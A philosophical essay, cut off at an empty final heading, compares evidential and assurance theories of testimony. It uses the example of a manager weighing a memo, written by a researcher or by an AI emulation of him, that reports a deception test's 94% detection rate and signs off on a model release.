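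Burge later gave up part of his position. According to Graham's *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori* (2018), Burge had come to think by 2011 that warrant from testimony always depends partly on sense experience, since the hearer must perceive the words. But he kept the default right.

Burge also applied it to computers. In 1977, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to help prove that four colours are enough for any map. The program checked 1,834 cases over more than a month, producing a proof too long for anyone to check by hand. Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, agree with Burge that the two mathematicians could accept the output by default, because the program did what they would have done themselves and they understood each kind of step. Burge contrasted this case with that of a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can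 follow, and whom a hearer could believe only because of a strong track record.

Duede and Davey put language models in the same position as the genius, because nobody can say what procedure a trained model follows. They add that a mathematician can get around this by checking the model's proof with a program that she does understand. The manager could get some of the same benefit from a simple program that counts how many deceptive answers the test flagged. It would confirm that the test flagged 940 out of 1,000, or 94%, but not that the labels were right or the cases were new. She would still need reasons to trust whoever made those claims.

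### Goldman's evidence for novices

Goldman asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Magnus argues in *On trusting chatbots* that chatbots pose a new challenge for the strategies people use with familiar sources. Some of Goldman's kinds of evidence still apply when the source is an emulation of a researcher, though they are often evidence about something different.

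Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot judge. The novice may still notice that one expert rebuts every point while the other leaves objections unanswered. Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first has superior expertise, but he warns that quick and smooth replies are a poor guide because skilled debaters can give them without having that expertise. This warning applies even more to a language model, so the manager would do better to have another researcher question the emulation and look for contradictions.

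**Credentials.** A degree shows that established experts found someone competent. Goldman adds that if proven experts train others, a novice can infer that the trainees have comparable expertise. This inference is weaker when the trainee is an emulation of the expert, because a supervisor normally watches a trainee work and can refuse to pass her, whereas the original may never have examined the emulation. The manager can infer from the original's degrees that the training material was probably good, but an assessment of the emulation itself by people who know the field would be much better evidence of its competence.

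**Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Evidence about interests and biases remains usable, and a novice can often get it easily. For the memo, the company's interests matter most.

Goldman considers track records possibly the best evidence a novice can have of an expert's reliability. Few people can say whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't. An emulation can build such a record faster than a person can, since it could answer thousands of questions whose answers the company already knows. But the record has to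 be the emulation's own, not the original's.

Sign-offs are harder to score than findings. If a released model causes serious harm, the approval looks bad, but a release that goes well may just have been lucky. If the emulation rejects an evaluation and the company drops the model, nobody may learn whether the evaluation was adequate.

DuVall concludes that language models can be credible experts in limited circumstances, but that they are not credible ordinary testifiers on the main theories of testimonial justification. These conclusions are consistent because a hearer can have strong evidence that a system is accurate about one subject and still have no general right to take its word.

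### How much a report should change the manager's mind

Bayes' rule shows how much difference accuracy makes. Let *H* be the claim that a finding is true and *R* the fact that a source reports it. In odds form, the rule is:

*P(H | R) / P(not-H | R) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(R | H) / P(R | not-H)]*

The odds that the finding is true after the report are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if the finding is true divided by its probability if the finding is false. Odds *o* correspond to a probability of *o* / (1 + *o*).

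The numbers in this example are invented. A surprising finding has a prior probability of 0.2, so its odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The original reports true findings with probability 0.9 and false ones with probability 0.1. The emulation also reports true findings with probability 0.9, but false ones with probability 0.3.

| Who reports the finding | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
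|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 | 2.25 | about 0.69 |
| The emulation | 0.9 / 0.3 = 3 | 0.75 | about 0.43 |
| The emulation and a copy that shares every error | 3 × 1 = 3 | 0.75 | about 0.43 |
| The emulation and an equally accurate independent source | 3 × 3 = 9 | 2.25 | about 0.69 |

If 200 of 1,000 such findings are true, the original would report 180 of the true ones and 80 of the false ones. The emulation would also report 180 true ones, but 240 false ones, so most of its surprising reports would be wrong. A company that tested the emulation only on the original's correct findings would see no difference between the two.

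The emulation's report is still evidence, since it more than doubles the probability. It would also be strong enough evidence for many less surprising findings. If the prior probability were 0.8, the same report would raise it to about 0.92.

The calculation does not include the speaker's intentions, understanding or responsibility. These could matter indirectly. For example, a researcher who has to answer for her claims may check them more carefully and so make fewer false reports, but her error rate would already reflect this.

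### When copies agree

If one emulation's report leaves the manager at 0.43, she might ask a second copy. Goldman explains why this could be useless with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. For two sources, *X* and *Y*, the combined likelihood ratio is *X*'s ratio multiplied by:

*P(Y reports H | X reports H, and H is true) / P(Y reports H | X reports H, and H is false)*

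A blind follower always agrees, so both probabilities are 1 and the second report adds nothing. The same is true of a copy that shares every error, so ten thousand such copies would still leave the manager's credence at 0.43.

This can happen even if the copies sometimes disagree. Goldman points out that if *Y* has a 0.8 chance of following *X* whether the finding is true or false, *Y*'s agreement still adds no evidence. Language models often vary their answers at random, so the manager might see two copies disagree occasionally and conclude that they think independently. She needs a copy that is less likely to agree when the first is wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the second copy repeats a true report 95% of the time and a false one 80% of the time. Its agreement would raise the probability from 0.43 to about 0.47, which hardly justifies waiting for it.

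Goldman describes two ways for a second opinion to be worth more. *Y* may bypass *X*, for example by running a separate experiment. Or *Y* may hear *X*'s reasons, look for problems that *X* missed, and agree only after dealing with them. A second copy could therefore add something by collecting new cases and repeating the test, though it might still make the same design mistakes as the first.

This also affects how much weight the manager should give to agreement between the emulation and the original. If the original examines the emulation's work and concurs, the manager has a partly independent opinion. But if the original announces a finding first, and an emulation built to predict the original's opinions then endorses it, the emulation is acting as one of the guru's followers. Its agreement adds less the more closely it imitates the original.

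### Where the error rates come from

The calculation is only as accurate as its inputs, and a layman rarely has them. The most important one here is the proportion of false findings that the emulation would report. To estimate it, someone must give the emulation false findings and count how many it reports, which requires knowing independently that they are false.

A small test can easily mislead. If the emulation's true rate is 0.3 and it faces ten false findings, there is about a 15% chance that it will report no more than one of them. It would then look as careful as the original. The past cases must also resemble the present one, and it may take an expert to tell whether they do. Researchers have to measure whether the original's error rates carry over to an emulation.

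The manager could ask an outside auditor for the rates. A strict global reductionist would object that she was still relying on testimony. Fricker's local reductionism seems to allow it, because it forbids only evidence that assumes the trustworthiness she is trying to establish. She would then need reasons to trust the auditor, but those are easier to find if the auditor has a public record and the emulation is a month old.

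Without an auditor, she could use a range for the probability that the emulation would report the finding if it were false. If that range is 0.1 to 0.6 and the other numbers stay the same, the finding's probability after the report is between about 0.27 and 0.69, which is too wide a range to base a release on.

I don't think this counts much against the evidential view. People seldom know human experts' error rates either, but they have had a long time to see whether engineers' bridges stand up and doctors' patients recover. They have no comparable experience with emulated researchers. So if the evidential view gives the manager little reason to believe the memo tonight, that may be the right result.

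### Believing a person and reading an instrument

A different objection is that the evidential view treats colleagues like thermometers. Richard Moran, for example, contrasts telling someone something with giving her evidence for it. In Faulkner, Longworth and colleagues (2012), *A Symposium on Paul Faulkner's Knowledge on Trust*, Paul Faulkner agrees with reductionists that a hearer needs a reason to believe a particular speaker, because speakers want influence while hearers want to be informed. But he thinks trust can supply this reason. The trust he means involves attitudes about the other person's attitudes to oneself, and nobody trusts a thermometer in this way.

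An evidential theorist can explain part of the difference between testimony and an instrument reading by pointing out that people can lie and thermometers cannot. A hearer therefore needs evidence about a person's honesty as well as her competence. This may not set all testimony apart, however. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the reply that a speaker could be a reliable robot that lacks the freedom to deceive. The manager would not need to assess such a robot's honesty, but she would still have to consider the honesty of the people who operated it.

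The evidential view has more trouble with what people owe each other. Guy Longworth suggests in the same symposium that if we know someone is competent and refuse to accept what she tells us, we treat her as insincere, and that doing this without good reason may be morally wrong. There is no such wrong in checking one thermometer against another. The evidential theorist can accept all of this and reply that it concerns manners or morals, since being polite to a colleague does not make her findings more likely to be true.

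That reply is fairly convincing for the 94% figure. It is less so for the sign-off, because the evidential view addresses how strongly the emulation's approval indicates that the evaluation is adequate, but not whether the emulation has the standing to approve anything.

The view also has a consequence that assurance theorists reject. Suppose a colleague finds a copy of the memo in the printer and knows everything the manager knows about the emulation. On the evidential view, he has exactly as much reason as she does to believe the 94% figure, even though the memo was addressed to her.

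## The assurance view and the speaker's responsibility

Many assurance theorists think the manager has a better reason to believe the 94% figure than the colleague at the printer does. Suppose the original wrote the memo himself and sent it to the manager. In telling her the figure, he took responsibility for its truth, whereas the colleague has only found out what he told someone else.

Angus Ross (1986), in *Why Do We Believe What We Are Told?*, denied that speakers offer their own words as evidence. He argued that an observer can treat a remark as a symptom of what someone believes, much as a doctor treats a rash as a symptom of an illness, but a speaker chooses what to say, so she can't easily see her own remark that way. It would be odd for the researcher to write, "I notice that I have put 94%, and what I put is usually true, so draw your own conclusions." The manager expects him to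 have decided on the figure by looking at the results, and to stand by it.

This describes speakers well, but it doesn't settle what hearers may do with their words. People don't offer their blushes as evidence either, but others learn from them. The assurance theorist also has to explain how the speaker's attitude to her words could give the hearer a reason to believe what she says.

### Believing a person

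Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, tries to explain this by developing Ross's idea. He argues that testimony centrally involves believing the speaker, which is different from believing the statement. Graham (2020), in *Critical Review of Richard Moran’s The Exchange of Words*, illustrates the difference with a man who says in a strong Scottish accent that he is Scottish. If the accent convinces you, you believe what he said without believing him. Similarly, if the manager accepts the 94% because she has seen the test results herself, she isn't relying on the researcher's word.

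Moran uses a pair of cases from the philosopher Paul Grice, which Faulkner retells in *Testimony and Trust* (2020). Someone shows Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X. Mr X would learn just as much if he came across the photograph by accident. If the person instead shows him a drawing of the same scene, he learns nothing about his wife unless he works out what the person is trying to tell him and takes their intention that he believe it as a reason to believe it. The researcher's memo is like the drawing, and the test software's log is like the photograph.

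Moran also argues that we normally stop trusting evidence, such as a footprint or a cigarette butt, once we learn that someone planted it to make us believe something. Yet speakers always produce their words deliberately, often to change our minds, and we don't discount them for that. He adds that if speech were only a fallible sign of what people believe, we ought to prefer a better sign, ideally mind reading.

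Graham rejects both arguments. We distrust the planted footprint because we imagine someone planting it to mislead us. Someone who thinks God arranged the evidence for the laws of nature so that people could discover them has no reason to distrust that evidence. And for many beliefs, asking is the only way to find out what a person thinks. Graham seems right about the footprint. A researcher who leaves labelled data on a colleague's desk has deliberately produced evidence that may be excellent.

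An example that Nickel adapts from Krista Lawlor provides a better objection to the mind-reading ideal. Henrik wants to know whether some leftovers are still edible, and a device accurately shows him that Serena believes they are. He may still be unable to conclude that they are edible, because he has recently had food poisoning and needs a stricter standard than hers. If Serena knows this, she can adjust what she tells him to his standard.

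The researcher might privately think the evaluation adequate because he has only used it to compare two tests for a paper. When he tells the manager that it is "adequate for release", he has to consider her decision and what would happen if he were wrong. An evidential theorist can correctly reply that this makes his statement better evidence than his private belief. But the example still shows that a person's word can be worth more than knowing exactly what they privately think.

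### How responsibility could supply a reason

We don't usually have a reason to do something merely because someone else wants us to, so it is unclear why the researcher's intention that the manager believe him should count. Moran answers that the researcher openly assumes responsibility for the truth of what he says. Graham reconstructs this account of telling as three intentions. In slightly simplified form, a speaker *S* tells an audience *A* that *P* when *S* produces an utterance with these intentions:

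1. *A* will gain a distinctive kind of reason to believe *P*.
2. *A* will recognise that *S* is openly, freely and knowingly taking responsibility for the truth of *A*'s belief, so that *A* may complain if *S* cannot meet that responsibility.
3. *A*'s recognition of this will help to explain how *A* gains the reason.

*A* must also actually recognise what *S* is doing. Otherwise, *S* has only tried to tell *A* something.

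Moran puts particular weight on the speaker's freedom. Lawlor (2019), in *Telling as Joint Action*, quotes his book as saying that a speaker's words have their special value for the hearer "only as a free declaration". A speaker can be free in this sense without deliberating. If someone blurts out to a friend a remark she meant to keep to herself, she has still told the friend and has to answer for it. Moran contrasts her with a person whose words result from electrical stimulation of the cerebral cortex. A hearer might learn something from those words without having to assume that the person understood them or meant to give anyone a reason.

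Faulkner compares this with believing someone who says what she is going to do. If a friend tells you she will come to dinner, you could treat her intention as evidence that she will come. Normally, though, you believe she will come because you think she has decided to. On Moran's view, the manager similarly believes the 94% figure because she thinks the researcher has decided to be responsible for her believing something true.

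According to Graham, a thoughtful hearer might reason that the speaker would not have given her a right to complain unless he could probably back up his claim. This reasoning is sensible, but as critics of the assurance view point out, it looks very much like an inference from evidence.

It also allows the colleague at the printer to benefit. Only the manager has the right to complain if the researcher cannot support the figure, but the colleague can see that the manager has this right and can draw the same conclusion from it. Graham compares this with speed limits, which only the police can enforce, although the threat of enforcement gives every driver a reason to expect others to keep roughly to the limit. So although Moran gave the assurance view its name, he rejects a claim many people associate with it, that only the person addressed receives the reason.

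### Candidate reasons and good reasons

A liar can also take responsibility, or at least appear to, so an assurance alone cannot make a belief reasonable. As Schmitt reconstructs it, Moran's response has two tiers. By choosing to give her assurance, the speaker makes her words a candidate reason for belief, but she cannot decide whether the reason is good or bad, because that depends on background conditions. Moran names two such conditions, the speaker's sincerity and whether she has done her epistemic duty, which roughly means taking proper care over the belief. Schmitt thinks the conditions may also include her knowledge, trustworthiness or reliability, or perhaps only the hearer's assumption that some of these conditions hold.

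On Moran's view, unlike an evidential theorist's, the background conditions matter only once someone has given an assurance. Suppose the researcher runs the test carefully and types "94%" in a draft, and the manager reads it over his shoulder. An evidential theorist could say that the draft is nearly as good as the finished memo, since the same careful work lies behind both. For Moran, the manager has evidence of what the researcher thinks but doesn't yet have his assurance. The researcher may want to check the sampling again before he vouches for the figure.

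If he then sends the memo, he has given her a candidate reason. It is a bad one if he carelessly misread a column of results, or if the test caught 88% and he reported 94% to please the company.

Moran distinguishes two kinds of sincerity, as Graham reports. A speaker may be sincere in believing what she says, or in having the reasons she presents herself as having, and she can be sincere in one way without the other. The researcher might believe the evaluation is adequate but have only a hunch to go on, or he might have an excellent case for its adequacy but be too anxious by temperament to believe it. Moran thinks it matters more to the hearer whether the speaker has the reasons, so the manager could do better with the anxious researcher than with the one who has a hunch.

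### Telling someone and merely asserting it

Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, gives the hearer a larger part. He imagines a woman telling a man, who evidently needs to know the time, that it is noon. If the man doesn't take this as any reason to believe it is noon, he slights her. A bystander who overhears her and doesn't believe her doesn't slight her, because she wasn't speaking to him. The man doesn't slight her either if he saw her bang her watch against a lamp-post, because he then doubts the watch and not the woman. Hinchman concludes that telling someone something is inviting him to trust you, and that the man slights the woman by declining her invitation. The manager could likewise doubt labels that an outside contractor supplied and still trust the researcher.

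Hinchman separates telling a person something from merely asserting it in her presence. Stephen wants to convince his partner Anna that she was cruel to her mother, but he knows telling her so will start a row. He therefore says, as if thinking aloud, that some of the remarks did seem a bit cruel. If this works, Anna gets evidence of what he thinks, but she cannot hold him to account as she could if he had told her. Researchers do something similar when they remark near a decision-maker that the numbers "look fine".

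A speaker can withdraw a telling without withdrawing the assertion. Hinchman imagines correcting someone about the history of the Liar Paradox. If you add "don't take my word for it" and name a book, you still assert the correction but withdraw your invitation to trust you. If you add that you may be confusing it with another paradox, you withdraw the assertion too. If the researcher wrote "94%, but have someone check the logs before you use this", he would still be reporting the figure, but the manager would have less right to complain that she had relied on him.

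An invitation to trust someone is no use if the person is untrustworthy. On Hinchman's account, the hearer's trust warrants her belief if the speaker is in fact trustworthy on the subject and there is no good evidence that she ought to have against his trustworthiness. She does not need positive evidence that he is trustworthy. Hinchman compares this with memory. Someone who remembers having cereal for breakfast may believe he had it without checking how often his memory has been right, as long as it is reliable about such things.

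Hinchman thinks this avoids two mistakes. On the reductionist view, he says, it is reasonable to take a speaker's word only when you have enough evidence not to need it. Non-reductionists have tended to give people some right to believe even an utterly untrustworthy speaker.

He also considers the objection that trust seems reasonable on some subjects but not others. If a colleague tells you that it has started to rain, you can take her word for it. If she simply tells you what consciousness is, she shows that she doesn't know how hard the question is, which is evidence that she is unreliable about it. The 94% figure is more like the claim about rain, since the researcher could have counted the answers that the test caught. The sign-off may be closer to the claim about consciousness, depending on how well anyone understands what makes an evaluation adequate. An experienced researcher would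 probably say what sort of release he had in mind and what still worried him, so a flat "adequate for release" might count slightly against him.

### Trusting someone to tell the truth

Faulkner distinguishes two kinds of trust. If you arrive at work without your keys, you may trust that a colleague who always comes in early will be there to let you in. This is a prediction, and if she is late you will be disappointed, but she has not betrayed you. If she had promised to meet you at the door, you would be trusting her to be there, and she could betray that trust. Faulkner thinks only this second kind of trust is important for the assurance view.

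His account needs trust because speakers can lie. A liar wants the hearer to believe him and appears to take responsibility for what he says, so his assurance can look exactly like a genuine one. The assurance view seems to become a form of reductionism if the hearer needs evidence that the assurance is genuine, and a form of non-reductionism if she may ignore the possibility of a lie unless she has reason to suspect one.

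Faulkner answers that a hearer who trusts a speaker expects him to treat her reliance on him as a reason to tell the truth, and thinks well enough of him to presume that he will. This presumption is not a belief, and it can survive some evidence against it, as when someone trusts an accused friend's claim of innocence. The presumption makes it reasonable for the hearer to treat the speaker's assurance as genuine. If he is lying or doesn't know whether what he says is true, her belief in what he says is still reasonable, but it is unjustified.

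Other assurance theorists, including Benjamin McMyler and Pamela Hieronymi, think that trusting a speaker involves believing he is trustworthy. In McMyler's version, the hearer bases this belief on the speaker's assurance. Faulkner objects that this version cannot explain why she took the assurance to be genuine. This is a good objection, but Faulkner's own account has a similar weakness. He traces the hearer's presumption to a general optimism about people, which would be a poor basis for releasing a model.

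The manager may be less exposed, because she can also have evidence about the researcher. Faulkner allows that someone with plenty of evidence for a claim may still base her belief on the speaker's word. If the manager had checked the researcher's results for ten years, she could defend the 94% by citing his record, but her actual reason for believing it might be that he told her.

Faulkner also claims that the assurance view explains why people's statements are reliable, which reliabilists leave unexplained. On this account, a person's statement is normally reliable because she decided to tell someone what she knew and so took responsibility for the hearer believing the truth. This is a convincing account of honest colleagues. But a reliabilist can accept it too, and add that statements can be reliable for other reasons, as the readings from an automatic weather station are.

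### Passing a challenge back

Assurance theorists also appeal to what happens when someone questions a belief. In Nickel's example, his friend Frost tells him that Shakespeare's diaries are not in the library, and Macy later challenges Nickel to show that this is so. Nickel can answer that Frost told him, without having to search the catalogue or the shelves, and this passes the challenge to Frost. If Frost has no good reason for the claim, people may criticise Frost as well as Nickel. If Frost heard it from someone else, the challenge may pass to that person.

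McMyler argues that an evidential view cannot explain this, because someone who draws a conclusion from evidence has to defend it herself. If she predicts dry weather from a barometer reading and it rains, she is the one who must answer for the prediction. An evidential theorist could reply that naming Frost simply states what one's evidence was. That explains why Nickel mentions Frost, but not so well why Macy may then demand an explanation from Frost.

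It is less clear how the right to pass on a challenge makes the original belief more likely to be true. Nickel describes one way, which an evidential theorist can accept: speakers who expect others to ask for their reasons try to say only what they can support, and hearers can take this into account.

Philosophers disagree about whether an overhearer has the same right. McMyler limits it to the person addressed. Nickel reports that Lawlor extends it to bystanders, while a study by John Turri provides some evidence that people do not ordinarily think bystanders have it. Nickel suggests this may be a matter of privacy, since demanding reasons from someone who wasn't talking to you is intrusive. At work, the colleague at the printer could probably walk over to the researcher's desk and ask. A published paper is presumably addressed to anyone who reads it.

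Less demanding versions of the assurance view, which Nickel calls norms of assertion views, don't require a special act of assurance. Many philosophers hold that one should assert only what one knows or has sufficient reason to believe. If so, asserting something may be enough to give hearers a right to rely on it. Most assurance theorists, however, want a real commitment, closer to a promise. Lawlor, for example, describes an assurance as a guarantee meant to end inquiry, at least for the time being. A student who writes a confident answer in an exam asserts something, but she doesn't expect the examiner to stop looking into the question.

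### What a speaker must be able to do

These versions require overlapping abilities in the speaker but differ in how strict each requirement is. The last column shows how the original expert would meet these requirements when sending the memo.

| Ability | What the different versions require | The original's memo |
|---|---|---|
| Act freely | Moran makes this essential, though a blurted remark passes. Hinchman requires the speaker to act on an intention, and Faulkner a decision to take responsibility. | He could have refused to send it, or asked for another week. |
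| Address someone | For Hinchman and McMyler, only the person addressed receives the special reason. Moran lets an overhearer use it too. On norms of assertion views, an assertion may be enough. | He writes to the manager, who has asked him. |
| Recognise the commitment | Moran requires the speaker to take on responsibility knowingly. In Faulkner's good case, the speaker also sees that the hearer needs to know and speaks for that reason. | He knows that she will decide on the release by morning and will rely on him. |
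| Answer a challenge | Moran gives the hearer a right to complain if the speaker has no adequate reasons. Hinchman calls an inability to give reasons an abuse of telling, but allows, on one reading of his view, that a reliable speaker may still have given the hearer a right to believe. | He can produce the labels, the sampling method and the results. |
| Retract | Hinchman describes how a speaker can withdraw her word while still asserting the claim, or withdraw both. The other versions do not list this separately, but it fits a commitment that someone freely takes on. | He can write again to say that she should no longer rely on the figure. |

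The researcher need not know that the manager has read the memo. In one of Lawlor's cases, a dying woman confesses to a crime but cannot see whether the person in the room has understood her. She still seems to have given that person a reason to believe her. A speaker can also answer some challenges briefly. If you have told someone that it is raining, Hinchman thinks "I just looked" is usually enough. Defending the 94% figure requires much more, and defending the sign-off requires reasons for thinking that the remaining errors are tolerable.

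An accurate instrument could also have given the manager the figure. The extra benefit she gets from the original is partly practical. If the board asks her how anyone knows that the test works on new cases, she can send them to him, and he has to answer. If he cannot, she can fairly complain that he misled her, even if the figure turns out to be right. A log file could contain everything he needs to answer, but somebody would still have to explain why those cases were a fair sample and why anyone should accept the labels.

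She also gets someone who should tell her if he finds a mistake. Suppose he discovers a week later that 400 of the 1,000 deceptive answers in the sample had been used to build the test, and that the test caught all 400. It caught 540 of the 600 new cases, or 90%. He should withdraw the 94% figure and tell her why. He doesn't have to withdraw the sign-off, because he took responsibility for it separately, and he may still think a test with a 90% detection rate is adequate for the release she described.

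## Does taking responsibility give a reason to believe?

If the 94% figure turns out to be wrong, the manager can complain to the original, because he took responsibility for it. It is less obvious that this gives her any reason to think the figure is right. Evidential and assurance theorists can agree that researchers take responsibility for their findings and that their colleagues rely on this. They disagree about whether a speaker who takes responsibility gives the hearer a reason for belief beyond the evidence that he is competent and honest.

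The dispute is about epistemic reasons, which help to justify a belief, not practical reasons, which make something worth doing. If the manager's bonus depended on believing the figure, she would have a practical reason to believe it, but she would know no more about how many answers the test caught. Schmitt accepts that an assurance can give someone a practical reason to trust the speaker, but denies that it gives an epistemic reason to believe what the speaker says.

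### Assuring and promising

Moran compares telling with promising. If a neighbour promises to weed your garden, you may rely on her to do it, and if she tells you that it rained in Portland, you may rely on her for that too. Schmitt finds three differences that weaken the comparison.

A promise needs someone to accept it. Suppose the neighbour makes her promise to Elmer and Alma, and Elmer accepts but Alma shrugs. If the weeds are still there next week, only Elmer can complain. An assurance doesn't depend on acceptance. If the manager shrugs at the original's memo, he has still told her that the figure is 94%, and she still has whatever reason his word provides.

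A promise binds the person who makes it even if she made it irresponsibly. You still have a good reason to rely on her, and you may hold her to it. But a careless assurance does not give you a good reason to believe anything, as Moran himself accepts.

The last difference is that a half-hearted promise binds as firmly as a solemn one, whereas "I'm certain it's 94%" is normally a better reason to believe the figure than "94%, I think".

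These differences remove an argument for the assurance view but do not refute it. The neighbour can keep her promise by weeding the garden, but vouching for the figure does not enable the original to make the test catch more answers. *Why Take Our Word For It?* (Maitra and Nolan 2008) makes a similar point about guarantees. If someone tells you house prices in your area are about to rise and they don't, you can complain that she misled you, but not that she failed to make them rise.

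### Whether an assurance is enough

Schmitt's first objection to the view itself is that an assurance is not enough to create an epistemic reason. He considers two ways it might do so.

One way taking responsibility could give the hearer a reason is by agreement. The speaker invites her to trust him, she accepts, and she then has a reason to do as she agreed, just as someone who accepts a dinner invitation has a reason to turn up. But practical considerations can outweigh this kind of reason. If someone credibly threatens to hurt the manager unless she stops trusting the original, she may have more reason to stop than to continue. The threat has no bearing on whether the test catches 94% of deceptive answers, so the reason it outweighs is not epistemic.

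The other way is for the speaker to offer to take responsibility for his statement, a benefit that gives the hearer a reason to accept it. But by the time he makes the offer he has already made the statement, carefully or carelessly, so he can only offer to take the consequences if he was careless. Schmitt compares this with someone who flips a coin, asks you to believe whatever it indicates, and undertakes to make amends if it misleads you. The company might well want such an undertaking from the original expert to cover its losses, but the undertaking would not make the claim more likely to be true.

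Schmitt allows that assurances are weak evidence. Someone willing to take the consequences is probably confident, and confident people are right somewhat more often. An evidential theorist can accept this.

Hinchman would reject the comparison with dinner, because he thinks telling gives a reason directly, not by way of evidence. But he also requires the speaker to be trustworthy on the subject, which leads to a problem Jennifer Lackey raised in chapter 8 of *Learning from Words* (2008).

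### Lackey's dilemma

An assurance theorist can explain testimony entirely in terms of what speaker and hearer owe each other, or can add a condition that connects the speaker's words to the truth, such as reliability. Lackey argues that neither option works. The first makes the view "genuinely interpersonal but epistemically impotent", as Wallbank and Reisner quote her in *Trust, Testimony, and Reasons for Belief*. On the second, she argues, reliability provides the whole reason to believe, and the relationship between speaker and hearer adds nothing.

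A colleague of the original might take full responsibility for everything she reports, answering every challenge and withdrawing the claim with an apology when she discovers a mistake. She might also be so bad at statistics that she is exactly as likely to report a false finding as a true one. The likelihood ratio of her reports is then 1, so the manager should be no more confident of a finding after hearing it from her. Another colleague says "94%, but don't hold me to it", and he is hardly ever wrong. The manager should believe him, even though he has refused responsibility for the claim.

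Maitra and Nolan apply the same reasoning to a man who guarantees that a certain tree is a scribbly gum. If you have ample evidence that he knows nothing about trees, accepting his guarantee will not give you knowledge. If you have evidence that he is an expert, he can simply say what the tree is.

The second half of the dilemma needs a little more argument, because reliability may be necessary without being all that matters. To show that responsibility adds no support, a critic has to show that the hearer's belief would be just as well supported if the speaker were equally reliable but took no responsibility.

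### The eavesdropper and the auditor

Lackey has a case that does this, which Schmitt quotes in full. Ben and Kate think they are alone in their office building and are discussing their co-workers' private lives, but Earl is eavesdropping. Ben tells Kate that their boss is having an affair with Irene, an intern. Kate and Earl both come to believe this solely because Ben said so. Ben's claim is true, and he has excellent grounds for it. Kate and Earl have the same background information about Ben's reliability and about the claim. Both are thinking normally, and neither has a defeater.

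Ben gave his assurance to Kate but not to Earl. If the assurance provides a special reason to believe, Kate has a reason that Earl lacks. Lackey and Schmitt find this implausible, since Earl's reason seems just as good as hers.

Something similar could happen with the emulation, if we suppose for now that it can give its word. It writes notes to the engineer who runs it, reporting that the test caught 940 of 1,000 deceptive answers. Six months later, an outside auditor who knows everything the engineer knew about the emulation reads the notes in the company's files. If only the engineer received the special reason, she has less reason to believe the figure than he did. That would be odd, because auditors spend much of their time reading what people wrote to each other. They may even prefer it to what people write to them, because the writers weren't trying to pass an audit.

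Ross and Hinchman would answer that Kate can resent Ben if he proves untrustworthy, and that Ben can feel slighted if Kate doesn't believe him. Lackey replies that Earl could resent Ben too, and that Ben could feel slighted by Earl. Schmitt thinks some difference remains, because anyone, including Earl, can blame Ben for saying something without good grounds, but only Kate can also blame him for going back on an offer she accepted. However, this is a difference in what Ben owes them, and it doesn't show that Kate's belief is better supported than Earl's.

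Moran instead says that the overhearer does have a reason to believe, but only because the speaker was assuring somebody. If you hear a stranger say that the rain in Spain falls mainly on the plain, you don't know whether to treat this as information about the weather until you know what the stranger is doing. Schmitt agrees that a listener needs some idea of what the speaker is doing, but points out that this is equally true if the words are evidence. He also doubts that the speaker has to be giving an assurance. Suppose you overhear someone answering a question and later learn that they were taking an exam. You might become less confident if the student was a beginner and the question was the hardest one, but you wouldn't conclude that you had never had any reason to believe the answer. Likewise, if the auditor learned that the notes were the emulation's answers in a test of its abilities,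 she would want to know how well it usually did in such tests.

### A scientist who takes it back

*Retraction and Testimonial Justification* (2020) argues that eavesdropper cases cannot settle whether taking responsibility gives a reason to believe. Some philosophers think that speakers have obligations to eavesdroppers too, and an assurance theorist could say that overhearing is a different way of learning things. The paper instead offers a case in which nobody is answerable for the claim anymore.

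Zane, an environmental scientist, investigates why a large number of trout died in a lake. He tells the local newspaper that the main cause was pollution from the Kemco paint factory. A few years later he wants a well-paid job at Kemco, so he tells the newspaper that he retracts his statement, without denying it or giving a reason. His former colleague Athavi believed the original statement, never looked into the matter herself, and knows why he retracted it.

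After Zane's retraction, Athavi still seems as justified as ever in blaming Kemco. But if new evidence showed that fertiliser had killed the fish, she could no longer complain that Zane had told her otherwise. So her right to hold Zane to his word cannot be what justifies her belief. An assurance theorist might reply that evidence began to justify her belief when the assurance lapsed. But the retraction need not have given her any new evidence about the fish, so she had the same evidence all along.

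One could reply that Zane's word justified her belief when he gave it, and that she has kept the belief since, much as someone who saw a heron on the roof goes on believing it was there after it has flown away. Moran would have difficulty giving this reply, because he thinks speakers can cancel the connection between their words and what they asserted. Assurance theorists may be able to give it if they don't make the justification depend on the speaker's continuing responsibility.

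When the original withdrew the 94% figure because the test's builders had already used 400 of the cases, the manager had to stop believing it. If he had withdrawn it only because the company's lawyers asked him to, and she knew this, she would have lost the right to hold him to it but could have kept believing it. The evidential view easily explains the difference, since only the first retraction was evidence that the figure was wrong.

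### Beliefs picked up from the air

Schmitt's remaining objection concerns children and others with little experience to reason from. If an assurance theorist rejects reductionism because nobody has observed enough to justify everything they take on trust, her own view faces a similar problem. A hearer has to recognise an assurance before accepting it, and someone with too little experience to judge whether people are reliable may also have too little to judge what they intend.

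The assurance theorist can object that recognising an ordinary assertion requires just as much. Schmitt answers that a hearer may not need to recognise the assertion. We pick up many beliefs without noticing who asserted them, and we can remember a fact without remembering that we used to believe it. He suggests that testimony gives a hearer a reason only if she believes something because someone asserted it. He leaves open how the hearer has to take in the assertion, so his alternative is unfinished.

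The objection doesn't apply to the manager, who knows she is reading a memo, but it might apply to her staff. After a month of meetings, most of them may believe that the test catches 94% of deceptive answers without knowing where the number came from.

### Replies on behalf of assurance

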